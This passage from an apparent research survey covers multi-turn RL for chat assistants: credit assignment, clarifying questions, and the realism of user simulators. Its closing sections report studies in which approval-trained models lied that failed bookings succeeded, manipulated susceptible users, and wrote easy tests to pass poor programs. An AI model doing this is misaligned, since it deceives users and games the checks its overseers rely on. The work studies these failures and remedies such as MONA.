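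But the digression also gets +0.18, because its return includes the later correction and MICA compares it with turn 2 of a conversation that was already going worse. This comparison doesn't consistently favour digressions, so the error should shrink over many conversations, but groups of four leave a lot of noise.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested MICA on EMPA, a benchmark of long emotional-support conversations that they also used to build the training environment. The methods in the two middle rows of the table both use the REINFORCE++ algorithm but assign credit differently.

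| Source of credit | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 15.7 | 13.3 | 53.5 | 68.9 |
| Total progress over the conversation | 31.7 | 33.6 | 57.2 | 74.2 |
| Immediate progress only | 50.3 | 36.9 | 62.8 | 78.3 |
| MICA | 58.2 | 41.5 | 68.4 | 84.2 |

For every model, scoring replies by immediate progress worked better than scoring them by the conversation's total. Counting later turns therefore doesn't help if the signal is too coarse to show which replies mattered. But this case probably favours immediate feedback, because the judge tracks changes in the user's needs instead of scoring whether a reply looks complete. A clarifying question might bring no measurable progress until later, and half of MICA's credit would then count against it.

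Replacing the training judge with either of two other models changed the average EMPA score by at most 2.7 points. Gains on two other tests of emotional intelligence were much smaller than on EMPA, at 1.7 points each for the 32B model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say a key limitation is that the method needs feedback after every turn, which real conversations seldom provide.

### Simulation, noise and the final scorer

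The methods differ most in what they require besides a finished conversation. The table counts extra simulated turns for a conversation of four turns.

| Method | Extra simulated turns | Main source of noise | Scores required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every reply | None | Luck and the other replies | One per conversation |
| Learned action values | None, but new logs each round | Prediction errors, especially for rare replies | One per conversation |
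| REFUEL | 2.5 on average | Luck in two continuations | One for each ending |
| ITPO | None | Turn rewards that shift during training | One per conversation |
| MICA | None | Small groups of diverging conversations | One after every reply |

By comparison, sampling three full continuations for each of two candidate replies at every turn would add 36 turns. ITPO and learned action values avoid these extra turns by training another model, which must run on every reply. Jiang and colleagues' approach suits a company with many real conversations, since the company can log them instead of building a user simulator. A developer with a good simulator but few users would find REFUEL easier to apply.

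None of these methods can correct a bad final score. Gao and colleagues scored finished conversations with an existing reward model, so any bias in that model toward long or agreeable conversations would also affect the scores of earlier turns. MICA depends less on any single judgment because it uses many smaller ones, but a judge that consistently scores reassurance as progress would reward it at every turn. The experiments use different tasks and models, so comparing their gains can't show which method divides credit best.

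### Whole-conversation preferences in teaching

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) compares turn-level and conversation-level feedback in a task called Education Dialogue. A teacher explains a topic to a student without knowing at first how the student prefers to learn, such as by discussion or hands-on activities. Google's Gemini wrote the original conversations, and two small T5 language models were trained on them to play the teacher and the student.

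The researchers trained the teacher on three kinds of preference label. For the first, a judge compared two replies by their likely effect on the conversation, without seeing what followed. For the second, the judge saw where each reply led before choosing. For the third, it compared two complete conversations that had started separately.

With standard RLHF, the teacher trained on complete conversations beat the one trained on the judge's forecasts in 60% of comparisons and the one trained on continued replies in 59%, with another language model judging. When Gemini judged, the teacher trained on complete conversations beat the one trained on forecasts in 55% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 82% at 3 billion.

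Seeing the continuations brought no benefit over forecasting, with a win rate of 48.5%. This is some evidence against the idea that a judge only needs to see what happens next. Shani and colleagues suggest that the labels become outdated because the continuations come from the teacher as it was before training. They add that comparing two replies from the same point can't show whether the conversation should have gone in a different direction. The first explanation is consistent with how REFUEL and Jiang and colleagues' method work, since both collect new conversations as the model changes.

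Shani and colleagues also developed an algorithm that does not use the Bradley–Terry reward model. It defines a reply's action value as the probability that a judge will prefer the finished conversation to a new one by the same model, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With Gemini as the judge, the algorithm's best version beat the forecast-trained teacher 72% of the time at the smaller model size and more than 90% of the time at the larger.

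These results are more about teaching style than learning. The judge is instructed to emphasise clarity, enthusiasm and participation, and to look beyond whether the student understood the topic. In the ITPO study's tutoring task, the assistant succeeds by giving the right answer itself. Neither score would reward a tutor for withholding a solution, because neither includes a later test of what the student can do alone. Jiang and colleagues cite a tutor by Nam and colleagues that plans broad teaching actions instead of exact wording, which leaves far fewer choices to assign credit to.

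### Rewarding a model for waiting

A developer can also reduce the need to divide a score among turns by ending conversations early. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* does this for mathematics and code problems that a simulated user reveals piece by piece. If the user reveals every piece, a correct final answer earns a score of 1. In 10% of the training conversations, the user stops before the problem is complete, and the model earns 1 only if its last reply says "Abstain".

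The model can't tell whether a conversation is about to stop. Waiting earns the reward if the conversation stops and still lets the model answer later if it continues. Ending a conversation early therefore scores an intermediate reply directly, so its credit doesn't have to be inferred from a much later result.

Training begins with complete problems and then moves to two-turn conversations, where at most one earlier reply can share the credit. The conversations get one turn longer, up to five turns, whenever the average reward reaches 80% of its level on complete problems. With this schedule, Qwen3-1.7B kept 71.9% of its performance in gradual conversations, compared with 63.2% when training mixed all lengths from the start and 58.8% without training.

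For the larger Qwen3-8B, the method raised that share from 62.6% to 75.1%. The model also recognised incomplete problems 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%. Rewarding only correct answers made the 1.7B model less likely to recognise incomplete problems than it was before training.

Training on too many incomplete problems teaches the model to abstain. If a fraction q of the conversations are incomplete, a model that always abstains scores q on average, while one that always answers scores (1 − q) times its accuracy. The untrained 1.7B model solved 44% of mathematics problems in gradual conversations. At that accuracy, always abstaining scores higher once q exceeds 0.44 / 1.44, or about 31%. The measured results fit this rough calculation. The model kept 70.8% of its performance with q at 20%, 62.6% at 30%, 47.1% at 40% and 27.4% at 50%.

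Waiting is still easier than asking, because the reward requires only the word "Abstain" and the simulated user supplies the next piece whatever the model writes. A model trained this way learns to detect that something is missing, but it isn't rewarded for identifying the missing fact or for asking a question about it that a real user could answer.

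## Whether simulated users stand in for real ones

Training on simulated continuations rewards a clarifying question according to what the simulated user does next. Questions seem more useful than they are if the simulated user always answers patiently, fully and correctly, and they seem pointless if it reveals its goal without being asked. In both cases the model learns when to ask from the simulator's behavior, which may differ from that of real users.

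### How the simulator sets the value of a question

Take the earlier request with a 60/40 split, where the assistant is right 90% of the time once it knows the reading and a question deducts 0.1. Let u be the chance that the user gives a usable reply. If the reply is no use, the assistant answers the likelier reading. Asking is then worth

0.9u + 0.54 × (1 − u) − 0.1 = 0.44 + 0.36u.

The table also shows a less ambiguous request, with an 80/20 split.

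| Chance of a usable reply | Asking, 60/40 split | Asking, 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| *Direct answer, for comparison* | *0.54* | *0.72* |

Suppose real users give a usable reply half the time, but the simulator always does. For the 60/40 request, training with the simulator exaggerates the benefit of asking but still teaches the model the right choice. For the 80/20 request, it teaches the model to ask, even though a direct answer would be slightly better.

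A simulated user that reveals its intended meaning in its opening message has the opposite effect. A direct answer is then worth 0.90 and a clarifying question only 0.80, so the model gets no examples in which asking helps.

Existing simulators can make clarifying questions look more or less useful than they are with real users. CollabLLM prompts its simulated user to make vague requests early on, to let the assistant ask for clarification, and to consider before every message whether the assistant has asked a question. Real users don't follow such a checklist, and some ignore questions.

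With a simpler prompt, simulated users tend to say too much. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared people planning a trip with chat models playing the same role. The chat models averaged between 2.8 and 6.6 stated preferences per message, while people averaged 0.9. When the assistant opened by asking how the user was, the person just said they were fine, while a chat model also asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. The true gap may be smaller, because a language model counted the preferences and the chat models often repeated the wording of their instructions, which made their preferences easier to spot.

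It is harder to say how often real users fail to answer. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 to label difficult behaviour in 2,155 real conversations, and found 78 cases in which a user refused a request for clarification or answered only part of it. That count alone doesn't give a value for u, which also depends on how many such requests the assistants made.

### Training one assistant per simulator

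A direct way to judge a simulator is to train an assistant with it and see whether people prefer the result. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this with several simulators in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on conversations of up to five turns, changing only the simulator between runs. Two language-model judges, given the user's goal, scored each conversation for helpfulness.

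All the simulators in the main comparison used Qwen2.5-14B:

- The basic role-play simulator followed CollabLLM's prompt.
- A second version started each conversation with a real person's opening message.
- A third also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who might answer a question with "just guess".
- The fine-tuned simulator learned to imitate the user's side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

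The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. For at least five turns, each person saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, picked one and continued from it. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons and beat the one trained with basic role-play in 57.3%. The role-play assistant beat the untrained one in 50.6%. The margins of error are about four points, so training with basic role-play had no detectable benefit.

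Automatic tests gave the same ranking and covered more simulators. The table's first two columns come from WildBench, where judges checked single replies against lists of criteria. The last two columns show the training judges' scores, out of 100, for conversations with two of the simulators.

| How the assistant was trained | Criteria met | Wins against untrained | Score with basic role-play | Score with fine-tuned simulator |
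|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.1% | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-play, real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-play, real opening and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |
| Single replies to real histories | 61.0% | 67.9% | 87.8 | 80.9 |

Training the assistant with a basic role-play simulator raised its score with that simulator by 20 points, but people didn't prefer the resulting assistant. A developer who tested it only with the same simulator would have seen a large improvement.

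Using a stronger model for role-play didn't help much. When Suh and colleagues replaced the persona simulator's model with Qwen3-32B, the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one went from 61.3% to 63.3%, a difference that could be chance. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14B to 32B raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. A more capable chat model may write more fluently without behaving more like a person.

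Suh and colleagues trained this assistant once with each simulator, so the margins of error don't include differences between training runs. Participants also chose a reply before seeing how the conversation would continue, much like the crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' live chats. The study therefore shows which assistant people preferred turn by turn, but it could miss some of the later benefit of a clarifying question.

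### Fixed histories or simulated users

The last row of the table gives a reason to doubt that training with simulators helps. That assistant was trained to write single replies to real conversation histories, and a judge scored each reply without any simulated continuation. It did better on WildBench than every assistant trained with role-play and about as well as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

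WildBench favours training on single replies because it also tests one reply to a stored history. In full conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the single-reply assistant under all five simulators tested. Those leads are small, and the study with people didn't include the single-reply assistant. On this evidence, an assistant trained to look ahead with a poor simulator can do worse than one trained without looking ahead.

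*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* gives a theoretical account of the trade-off. A model trained on fixed histories doesn't practise recovering from its own mistakes, because another model wrote the earlier replies. A simulator lets it practise, but adds errors of its own. Let δ measure how far the simulated user's next message differs in distribution from a real user's, and let R be the largest possible reward per turn. Over H turns, the simulated and real totals can differ by at most

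R × δ × H(H + 1) / 2

if δ is the same throughout. For seven turns that is 28Rδ. Early errors count most because they affect everything that follows.

This limit is a worst case and assumes a reward at every turn. When only the final result earns a reward, as in the paper's experiments, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 7Rδ, which grows in proportion to the number of turns. A simulator can have a large δ without doing harm, for example if it words its answers differently from people but gives the same information.

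The experiments used Gemma-3-4B, trained on mathematics and document-editing conversations modelled on CollabLLM's. They also included a reproduction of CollabLLM, trained with DPO on preference pairs collected in advance. The table gives the average of three runs, and document scores are BLEU.

| Training | Documents | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| CollabLLM, offline DPO | 33.1 | 82.3% |
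| Fixed histories | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

The uncalibrated simulator was a prompted Qwen2.5-7B. Training with it improved results in mathematics but made results on documents clearly worse than with no training. Calibrating the simulator reversed that loss, but the calibrated simulator's lead over fixed histories on documents is well within the variation between runs, as is its lead over the uncalibrated simulator in mathematics.

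CollabLLM's small gain in documents could also be due to chance. The reproduction doesn't refute the original results, because it left out the online training that Wu and colleagues used for their main results. The untrained Gemma also had a prompt that encouraged clarifying questions, and it already solved most of the mathematics problems.

The larger problem is that the simulator was calibrated on conversations in which Qwen3-235B played the user, although the paper describes the method as aligning the simulator with human behaviour. The same model played the user in the final tests and judged the mathematics answers. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant does better when the simulated user it trains with resembles the one it is tested with. No people took part, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either simulated user behaves like a person.

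### Simulators built from human text

Chat models are an odd choice for playing users, because their developers trained them to be helpful, clear and consistent. Kang and colleagues argue for using base models instead, meaning models that have only learned to continue text. If c is the conversation so far, u the next message and z everything about the speaker that the text doesn't state, people's messages follow

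p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

Many different people could have written the conversation so far, and each would continue it differently. Kang and colleagues call a model that reproduces this range a *persona mixture model*. A base model moves towards this mixture as it trains on human text, but chat training pushes it towards a single voice.

Base models sometimes go off topic, so the researchers also tested *tandem models*, in which the base model writes several candidate messages and a chat model picks one without rewriting it. This keeps the base model's variety but filters out messages that don't fit.

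Kang and colleagues tested both approaches against human messages from five collections, including Reddit, chats with AI and task-oriented conversations between people. On a scale where 1 means that generated and human messages are indistinguishable, base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three of the collections, and chat models scored substantially lower. The tandem model also came closest to the order in which people state facts, make requests and so on in a booking task. These tests show that the messages look human, but Kang and colleagues didn't train an assistant with either kind of simulator.

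Phan and colleagues went further and trained agents. They first trained their simulator, MIMESIS, on 62 collections of conversations to predict people's messages. They then trained it on the 2,155 labelled conversations, in which people had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 difficult behaviours, such as changing the requirements or leaving a clarifying question unanswered.

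On a benchmark that compares simulated users with human reference conversations, the 9B version of MIMESIS scored 94.0, against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. Much of that lead came from how the simulated users released information over the conversation, which determines the value of a question. Agents trained with MIMESIS as the user averaged 29.5 across eight environments, against 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The advantage held under nine other simulated users, but all nine were language models.

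Suh and colleagues' simulator learned from people's chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which almost never asked clarifying questions in Shaikh and colleagues' tests, so it may have had few examples of how people answer them. As training changes the assistant, conversations also become less like those the simulator has seen. The simulator's replies then become less reliable, and the assistant can exploit the mistakes.

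Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less chance to build up. But as they acknowledge, a short simulation may end before the benefit of a clarifying question appears. Another option is to retrain the simulator on people's conversations with the new assistant, but this brings back much of the expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

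### Behaviour, goals and shared blind spots

Most work on realism concerns how simulated users behave, such as whether they are too cooperative or too articulate. But they may also know too much. Kang and colleagues point out that a model struggles to "unknow" facts when it plays someone with less education. A simulated beginner might readily say which tokenizer the code should use, even though a real beginner wouldn't understand the question. Training would then reward questions that many users can't answer.

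Correcting such behaviour can go too far. In one of MIMESIS's 24 training tasks, two-thirds of the conversations called for a difficult behaviour, and Phan and colleagues didn't set that share to match real conversations. If the trained simulator refuses to answer more often than people do, it will make questions look less useful than they are.

Simulated users with the wrong goals can mistrain a model even if their behaviour is perfectly realistic. Suppose simulated users split 60/40 between two readings of a request, but real users split 95/5. A direct answer is worth 0.54 in training and about 0.86 with real users, so the model learns to ask a question that most people don't need.

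Goals in simulations are also more definite than many real ones. Suh and colleagues gave each simulated user a summary of what a real person wanted. A language model wrote the summary after reading the whole conversation, so the simulated user can say at the start what the real person may have worked out only by the end. In the conversations that Phan and colleagues labelled, the most common difficulty was that users judged the answer by a standard they hadn't stated (285 cases). In another 94 cases, users added or tightened requirements along the way.

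Shared blind spots are harder to notice because they produce no disagreement. Suppose the assistant, the simulated user and the judge come from the same model family, and the assistant asks whether a meeting is "next Friday". All three may take that to mean one day, while many people would take it to mean another. The simulated conversation then succeeds, and the judge gives it full marks. In Suh and colleagues' training, the assistant, the simulators and one of the two judges were all Qwen models. The researchers reduced this risk by using judges from three other developers for WildBench and by testing with people.

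Kang and colleagues suggest that an assistant may improve only with simulated users if it can tell them from real ones. They propose training the simulator against a classifier that reads the assistant's internal activity, until the classifier can no longer tell the two kinds of user apart.

### Checking simulators against people

The easiest way for developers to check a simulated user is to compare its messages with what a person wrote at the same points in a held-out conversation. This reveals stiff wording or preferences stated too early, but it can't show how that person would have answered a question the original assistant never asked.

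Testing an assistant with several simulators can reveal that it has learned one simulator's quirks, if the simulators differ enough. Suh and colleagues' persona-trained assistant trailed the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator by only about 1 point when role-play models acted as the user, but by 6.0 points when a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on different WildChat conversations, did. Testing with several simulators won't expose a fault they all share.

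Developers can also check whether a task is equally difficult with real and simulated users. Phan and colleagues compared success rates on τ-bench, where an agent uses tools to handle a user's request. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and 82.4–84.4% of the time with users simulated by three leading chat models. With small off-the-shelf Qwen models as users, the success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users. Simulators trained for the purpose came within 10.3 points of the real-user rate. A matching success rate would not show that a simulator behaves like real users, because one that volunteers too much and misunderstands too often could reach the same average if the two errors cancel out.

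Of these checks, only live studies show whether people benefit, but small ones miss small effects. With over 90 participants per pair of assistants, Suh and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 5 or 6 points. Detecting a 2-point lead would take roughly seven to nine times as many people.

Wu and colleagues' CollabLLM study with 201 people found higher satisfaction, and the RLHS study found that shoppers made better purchases after the assistant had hindsight training. Both methods relied on prompted simulators, which can evidently be good enough for some purposes. The CollabLLM result seems to conflict with that of Suh and colleagues, who used the same role-play prompt and found no benefit. But Suh and colleagues trained a smaller assistant on general chats, rewarded helpfulness rather than interactivity, and had people choose between single replies rather than rate longer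 stretches of conversation. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, so CollabLLM's success is weak evidence that role-play will work with another task or reward.

The RLHS result depends less on realistic conversation because its simulation mainly had to establish whether a product had a listed feature. This is much easier than predicting how a person will answer a question they hadn't considered.

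## Needless questions and steering the user

Scoring replies by what happens later corrects for judges that undervalue questions, but it can teach a model new faults. The model may learn to ask when the request is already clear, because the penalty for asking is too small or questions earn a bonus of their own. It may also learn to make users easier to satisfy instead of helping them more.

### The price of a question

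In the earlier worked example, a direct answer was worth 0.9p, where p is the probability of the likelier reading. If a question carries a deduction of c, asking is worth 0.9 − c and scores higher whenever

p < 1 − c / 0.9.

Setting c at 0.1 gives the earlier threshold of about 89%. If a developer sets it at 0.01 instead, the threshold rises to 99%. Suppose 95% of users mean the same thing. With c at 0.01, asking scores 0.89 in training and a direct answer scores 0.855. But if the real burden of a question is 0.1, asking is worth only 0.80, and 19 in 20 users have to answer a question that doesn't change the reply they get.

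A bonus for engagement can remove the threshold. If each question receives a bonus of 0.15 and a penalty of 0.1, asking adds 0.05 to the score even when every user means the same thing. Each further question adds the same amount, so the model keeps asking until the conversation reaches its limit. CollabLLM prevents this by capping its interactivity rating for the whole conversation, but its code-trained model still asked for clarification of clear questions more often than it did before training.

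### Scoring the whole exchange

RegretBench, the benchmark in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, puts a price on both long conversations and useless questions. Each request has a list of possible meanings, and the simulated user has one of them in mind. The assistant can ask up to five questions in its own words. A conversation's reward is

R = U − C − P.

U is 1 if the assistant's final answer fits the user's meaning and 0 otherwise. C is proportional to the number of tokens the assistant writes. P is the sum of penalties for events such as asking about something irrelevant, asking again once the meaning is clear, or failing to answer before the limit.

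*Regret* is the reward of a reference planner minus the model's reward. The planner uses a list of possible meanings that the model is not given. Normalized regret divides this difference by how much more reward the planner gets than the best immediate answer, so 0 means the model did as well as the planner and 1 means it did no better than the best immediate answer.

The table shows four models' results on factual questions with a cooperative simulated user.

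| Model | Found the right meaning | Questions asked | C | P | Reward | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 71.1% | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning almost equally often, but Scout's reward was 0.22 lower. About half of that gap came from its longer messages and half from penalties. Its normalized regret of 0.97 means that its questions gained it barely more reward than they lost. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded less often than Scout but earned a higher reward. K2Think V2 was the most extreme case, with a 74% success rate but a reward of about −4.2, mostly because it wrote so much.

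The ranking depends on the size of the token penalty. Gemini and GPT-4.1 are practically tied, but if the penalty per token were doubled and the models behaved the same way, GPT-4.1 would lead by 0.55 to 0.52. If it were halved, Gemini would lead by 0.73 to 0.72. The penalty also counts only the assistant's words. A short request for five years of household income would incur almost no penalty in C, though the user might spend an hour finding the figures.

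Asking questions was less worthwhile when users were less helpful. When the simulated user sometimes contradicted itself, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked more than twice as many questions, its success rate fell to 67%, and its normalized regret rose to 1.00. In a separate test on product recommendations, only one of the three models did better than recommending a product immediately, and only slightly better.

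RegretBench can't show how often models question a clear request, though, because it includes only requests that are visibly ambiguous from their wording and have no dominant reading.

### Counting wrong guesses and poor questions

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* counts three kinds of mistake separately. Its simulated user has a short list of preferences that together determine what the request means. If the assistant makes a wrong assumption and answers, the user states the preference that the answer violated. If the assistant asks about a preference on the list, the user reveals it. If the assistant asks about anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgment.

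Each preference that the user has to correct without having been asked counts as one wrong assumption. Each question about something already asked or settled counts as one repeated question. An irrelevant question counts as

1 / I^(1 − r/n),

where I is the number of sensible readings, n is the number of preferences and r is how many of them are settled so far. Irrelevant questions therefore count for less at the start, when the assistant knows least.

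Suppose a user asks how many goals Ronaldo scored and means the Brazilian player, not the Portuguese one. There are two readings and one preference, so I = 2 and n = 1. A very cautious assistant might score as follows:

| What the assistant does | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the user wants a total or a table | 0 | 0 | 1/2¹ = 0.5 |
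| Asks which Ronaldo, and learns that it is the Brazilian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks the user to confirm that | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks whether to list sources | 0 | 0 | 1/2⁰ = 1 |
| Gives the right total | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole conversation** | **0** | **1** | **1.5** |

An assistant that only asks which Ronaldo the user means makes no mistakes, while one that assumes the Portuguese player, is corrected and then answers makes one mistake, a wrong assumption. According to the paper, the three counts aren't directly comparable, so a developer who wanted to train on them would still have to decide how many needless questions are as bad as one wrong assumption.

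The researchers tested several instructions with GPT-5.4. The table shows averages per conversation on AmbigQA. A *clean* conversation has none of the three mistakes.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Always clarify ambiguities | 59.8% | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
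| Rules drawn from earlier mistakes | 64.7% | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

Telling the model to always clarify prevented about 0.5 wrong assumptions per conversation but raised the two counts of poor questions by a combined 2.6, or about five for every wrong assumption avoided. It also lengthened conversations from 1.9 turns to 4.2.

The instruction worked better for drawing charts from a table, where there are fewer things to ask about. It prevented 0.43 wrong assumptions per conversation, added 0.68 to the counts of poor questions and raised the clean share from 19.9% to 29.6%.

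A conversation can go smoothly just because the model happened to guess what the user meant. The researchers turned 1,142 AmbigQA questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading of a question. A model that always answered one valid reading without asking anything would be right the first time in 1,142 of them, or 31%. GPT-5.4 without instructions did almost exactly as well.

The rules in the last row came from an automated review of 600 conversations. They tell the model to ask about every real ambiguity in one message, accept the user's reply as final and follow obvious conventions without asking. They improved the clean share in all three benchmark tasks, but they also tell the model that the requests it will face are ambiguous, a hint that a chat model doesn't get in ordinary use.

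### Questions whose answers the model can't use

Whether a request is worth clarifying also depends on what the model knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows both answers has a reason to ask which film the user means, but if it knows only one, asking won't help when the user names the other film.

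Tang and colleagues therefore base the decision on how many valid answers the model can give. It should say it doesn't know if it has none, answer if it has one, and ask a clarifying question if it has two or more.

To estimate that number, their method has the model list possible answers and write a more specific question for each. The model answers each specific question several times, and the method keeps only the answers that the model repeats reliably. This gave the best decisions overall in their tests on factual questions. Describing the rule in a prompt brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to ask, answer or abstain.

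The rule for a single known answer is debatable. Suppose 60% of users mean the film that the model knows, and the model is always right about that film. Answering immediately is worth 0.60 and asking is worth 0.50, because the question burdens everyone and the model can't help the other 40%. But if a wrong answer is worth −1 and "I don't know" is worth 0, answering immediately falls to 0.20 and asking stays at 0.50. The model could avoid most of this harm without asking, by naming the film in its answer.

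This argument also applies to training data. If a label marks a request as ambiguous for everyone, a small model trained on it will learn to ask questions whose answers it can't use.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and finds that the assistant has deleted all the files.

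The commentator thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the general rule in an earlier version of the spec as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The rule is a guideline, which means users and developers can override it. Stating an assumption often interrupts users less than asking a question, since a user who meant something else can correct it and everyone else can read on. Stating it doesn't help much if the assistant has already acted.

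OpenAI updated the document on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises but list no change to the rule on clarifying questions, though they refer to other small changes. The phrase "when appropriate" doesn't specify how large the penalty for a question should be, so developers still have to choose one when they turn the rule into a reward.

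OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also says that models should give critical feedback when appropriate and avoid steering users with an agenda. A score based on later satisfaction makes it hard to distinguish such feedback from steering, because good advice and manipulation can both change what a user wants.

### Changing the user instead of the result

A user's final rating depends on the result and on what the user wanted, expected and chose to report. Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error. The assistant can raise the rating by finding another way to book. It can also raise the rating by talking the user out of the trip, persuading them such failures are normal, or claiming the booking succeeded and collecting the rating before they find out.

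Clarifying questions can also steer users toward accepting less. "Would a rough outline be enough?" is a useful question if the user is in a hurry. But an assistant that gets higher ratings when users expect less has a reason to ask everyone, including people who came for a finished report.

One protection against steering is to give each simulated user a fixed goal and score the result against it, whatever the user says later. Wu and colleagues do this for the task-success part of CollabLLM's reward. The model then earns nothing for task success by talking the simulated user out of the goal, even when the goal is a bad plan and the user is right to drop it.

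### Models trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on simulated users' approval in conversations about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. They used KTO, which learns from replies individually rated good or bad instead of from preference pairs.

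Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged bad habits in users who approved of such replies, and left out the risks of a decision when users tended to be pleased after making it. When a booking failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from booking at all. Larger models from another family, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

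The model could also single out susceptible users. When only 2% of the simulated users in the conversations about personal problems rewarded harmful replies, it learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else. Such a model is hard to catch by sampling, because a random sample of 100 conversations would include no susceptible user about 13% of the time.

Even a small group of susceptible users can matter. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a manipulative reply raises their ratings by 0.5 but lowers other users' ratings by 0.5. Using it with everyone would lower the average rating by 0.48, while using it only with the susceptible users would raise the average by 0.01.

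The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little in the conversations about personal problems, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying but taught it to divert the user from booking, which is harder to detect. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often hardly changed.

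These results don't show that looking further ahead makes steering worse. Conversations in two of the four settings ended after a single reply, so a model could learn manipulation from the ratings without any later turns. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm. However, training was unstable, and they suspect their method was too weak to exploit the longer horizon.

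Language models simulated all the users, and the researchers call the setting with risky decisions unrealistic. They cite a study with human annotators by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who judge their answers.

More realistic simulated users could increase the danger that a model learns to steer the user. A model earns no reward for persuasion if the simulated user never gives up its goal, but a simulated user made more lifelike using real conversations may also be easier to flatter or wear down.

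### Rewarding a forecast instead of the outcome

MONA, the method from Farquhar and colleagues, takes the opposite approach to training on later outcomes. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the reply with the highest expected value of

r(now) + γ r(next step) + γ² r(the step after) + …,

while MONA favours the one with the highest

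r(now) + a(now),

where a(now) is an overseer's forecast of the reply's later benefit. The overseer may take as long as needed and consult other people or models.

Under MONA, an assistant gains nothing by preparing the user to give a better rating three turns later. If the overseer can see that the booking system failed, it has little reason to approve a sudden warning about the weather. Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a simple causal model of training, that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only its current reward and approval. A MONA agent could still gain by misleading the overseer, and MONA doesn't remove bad habits that a model learned elsewhere.

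In one MONA experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A judge rewarded the model for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole task, and the model earned more reward if its program passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were too easy, so it earned high rewards for poor programs. With the same rewards, a model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote programs that did better on the researchers' own tests. An assistant that led a user to ask for only a rough outline, then got full marks for writing one, would be using a similar trick.

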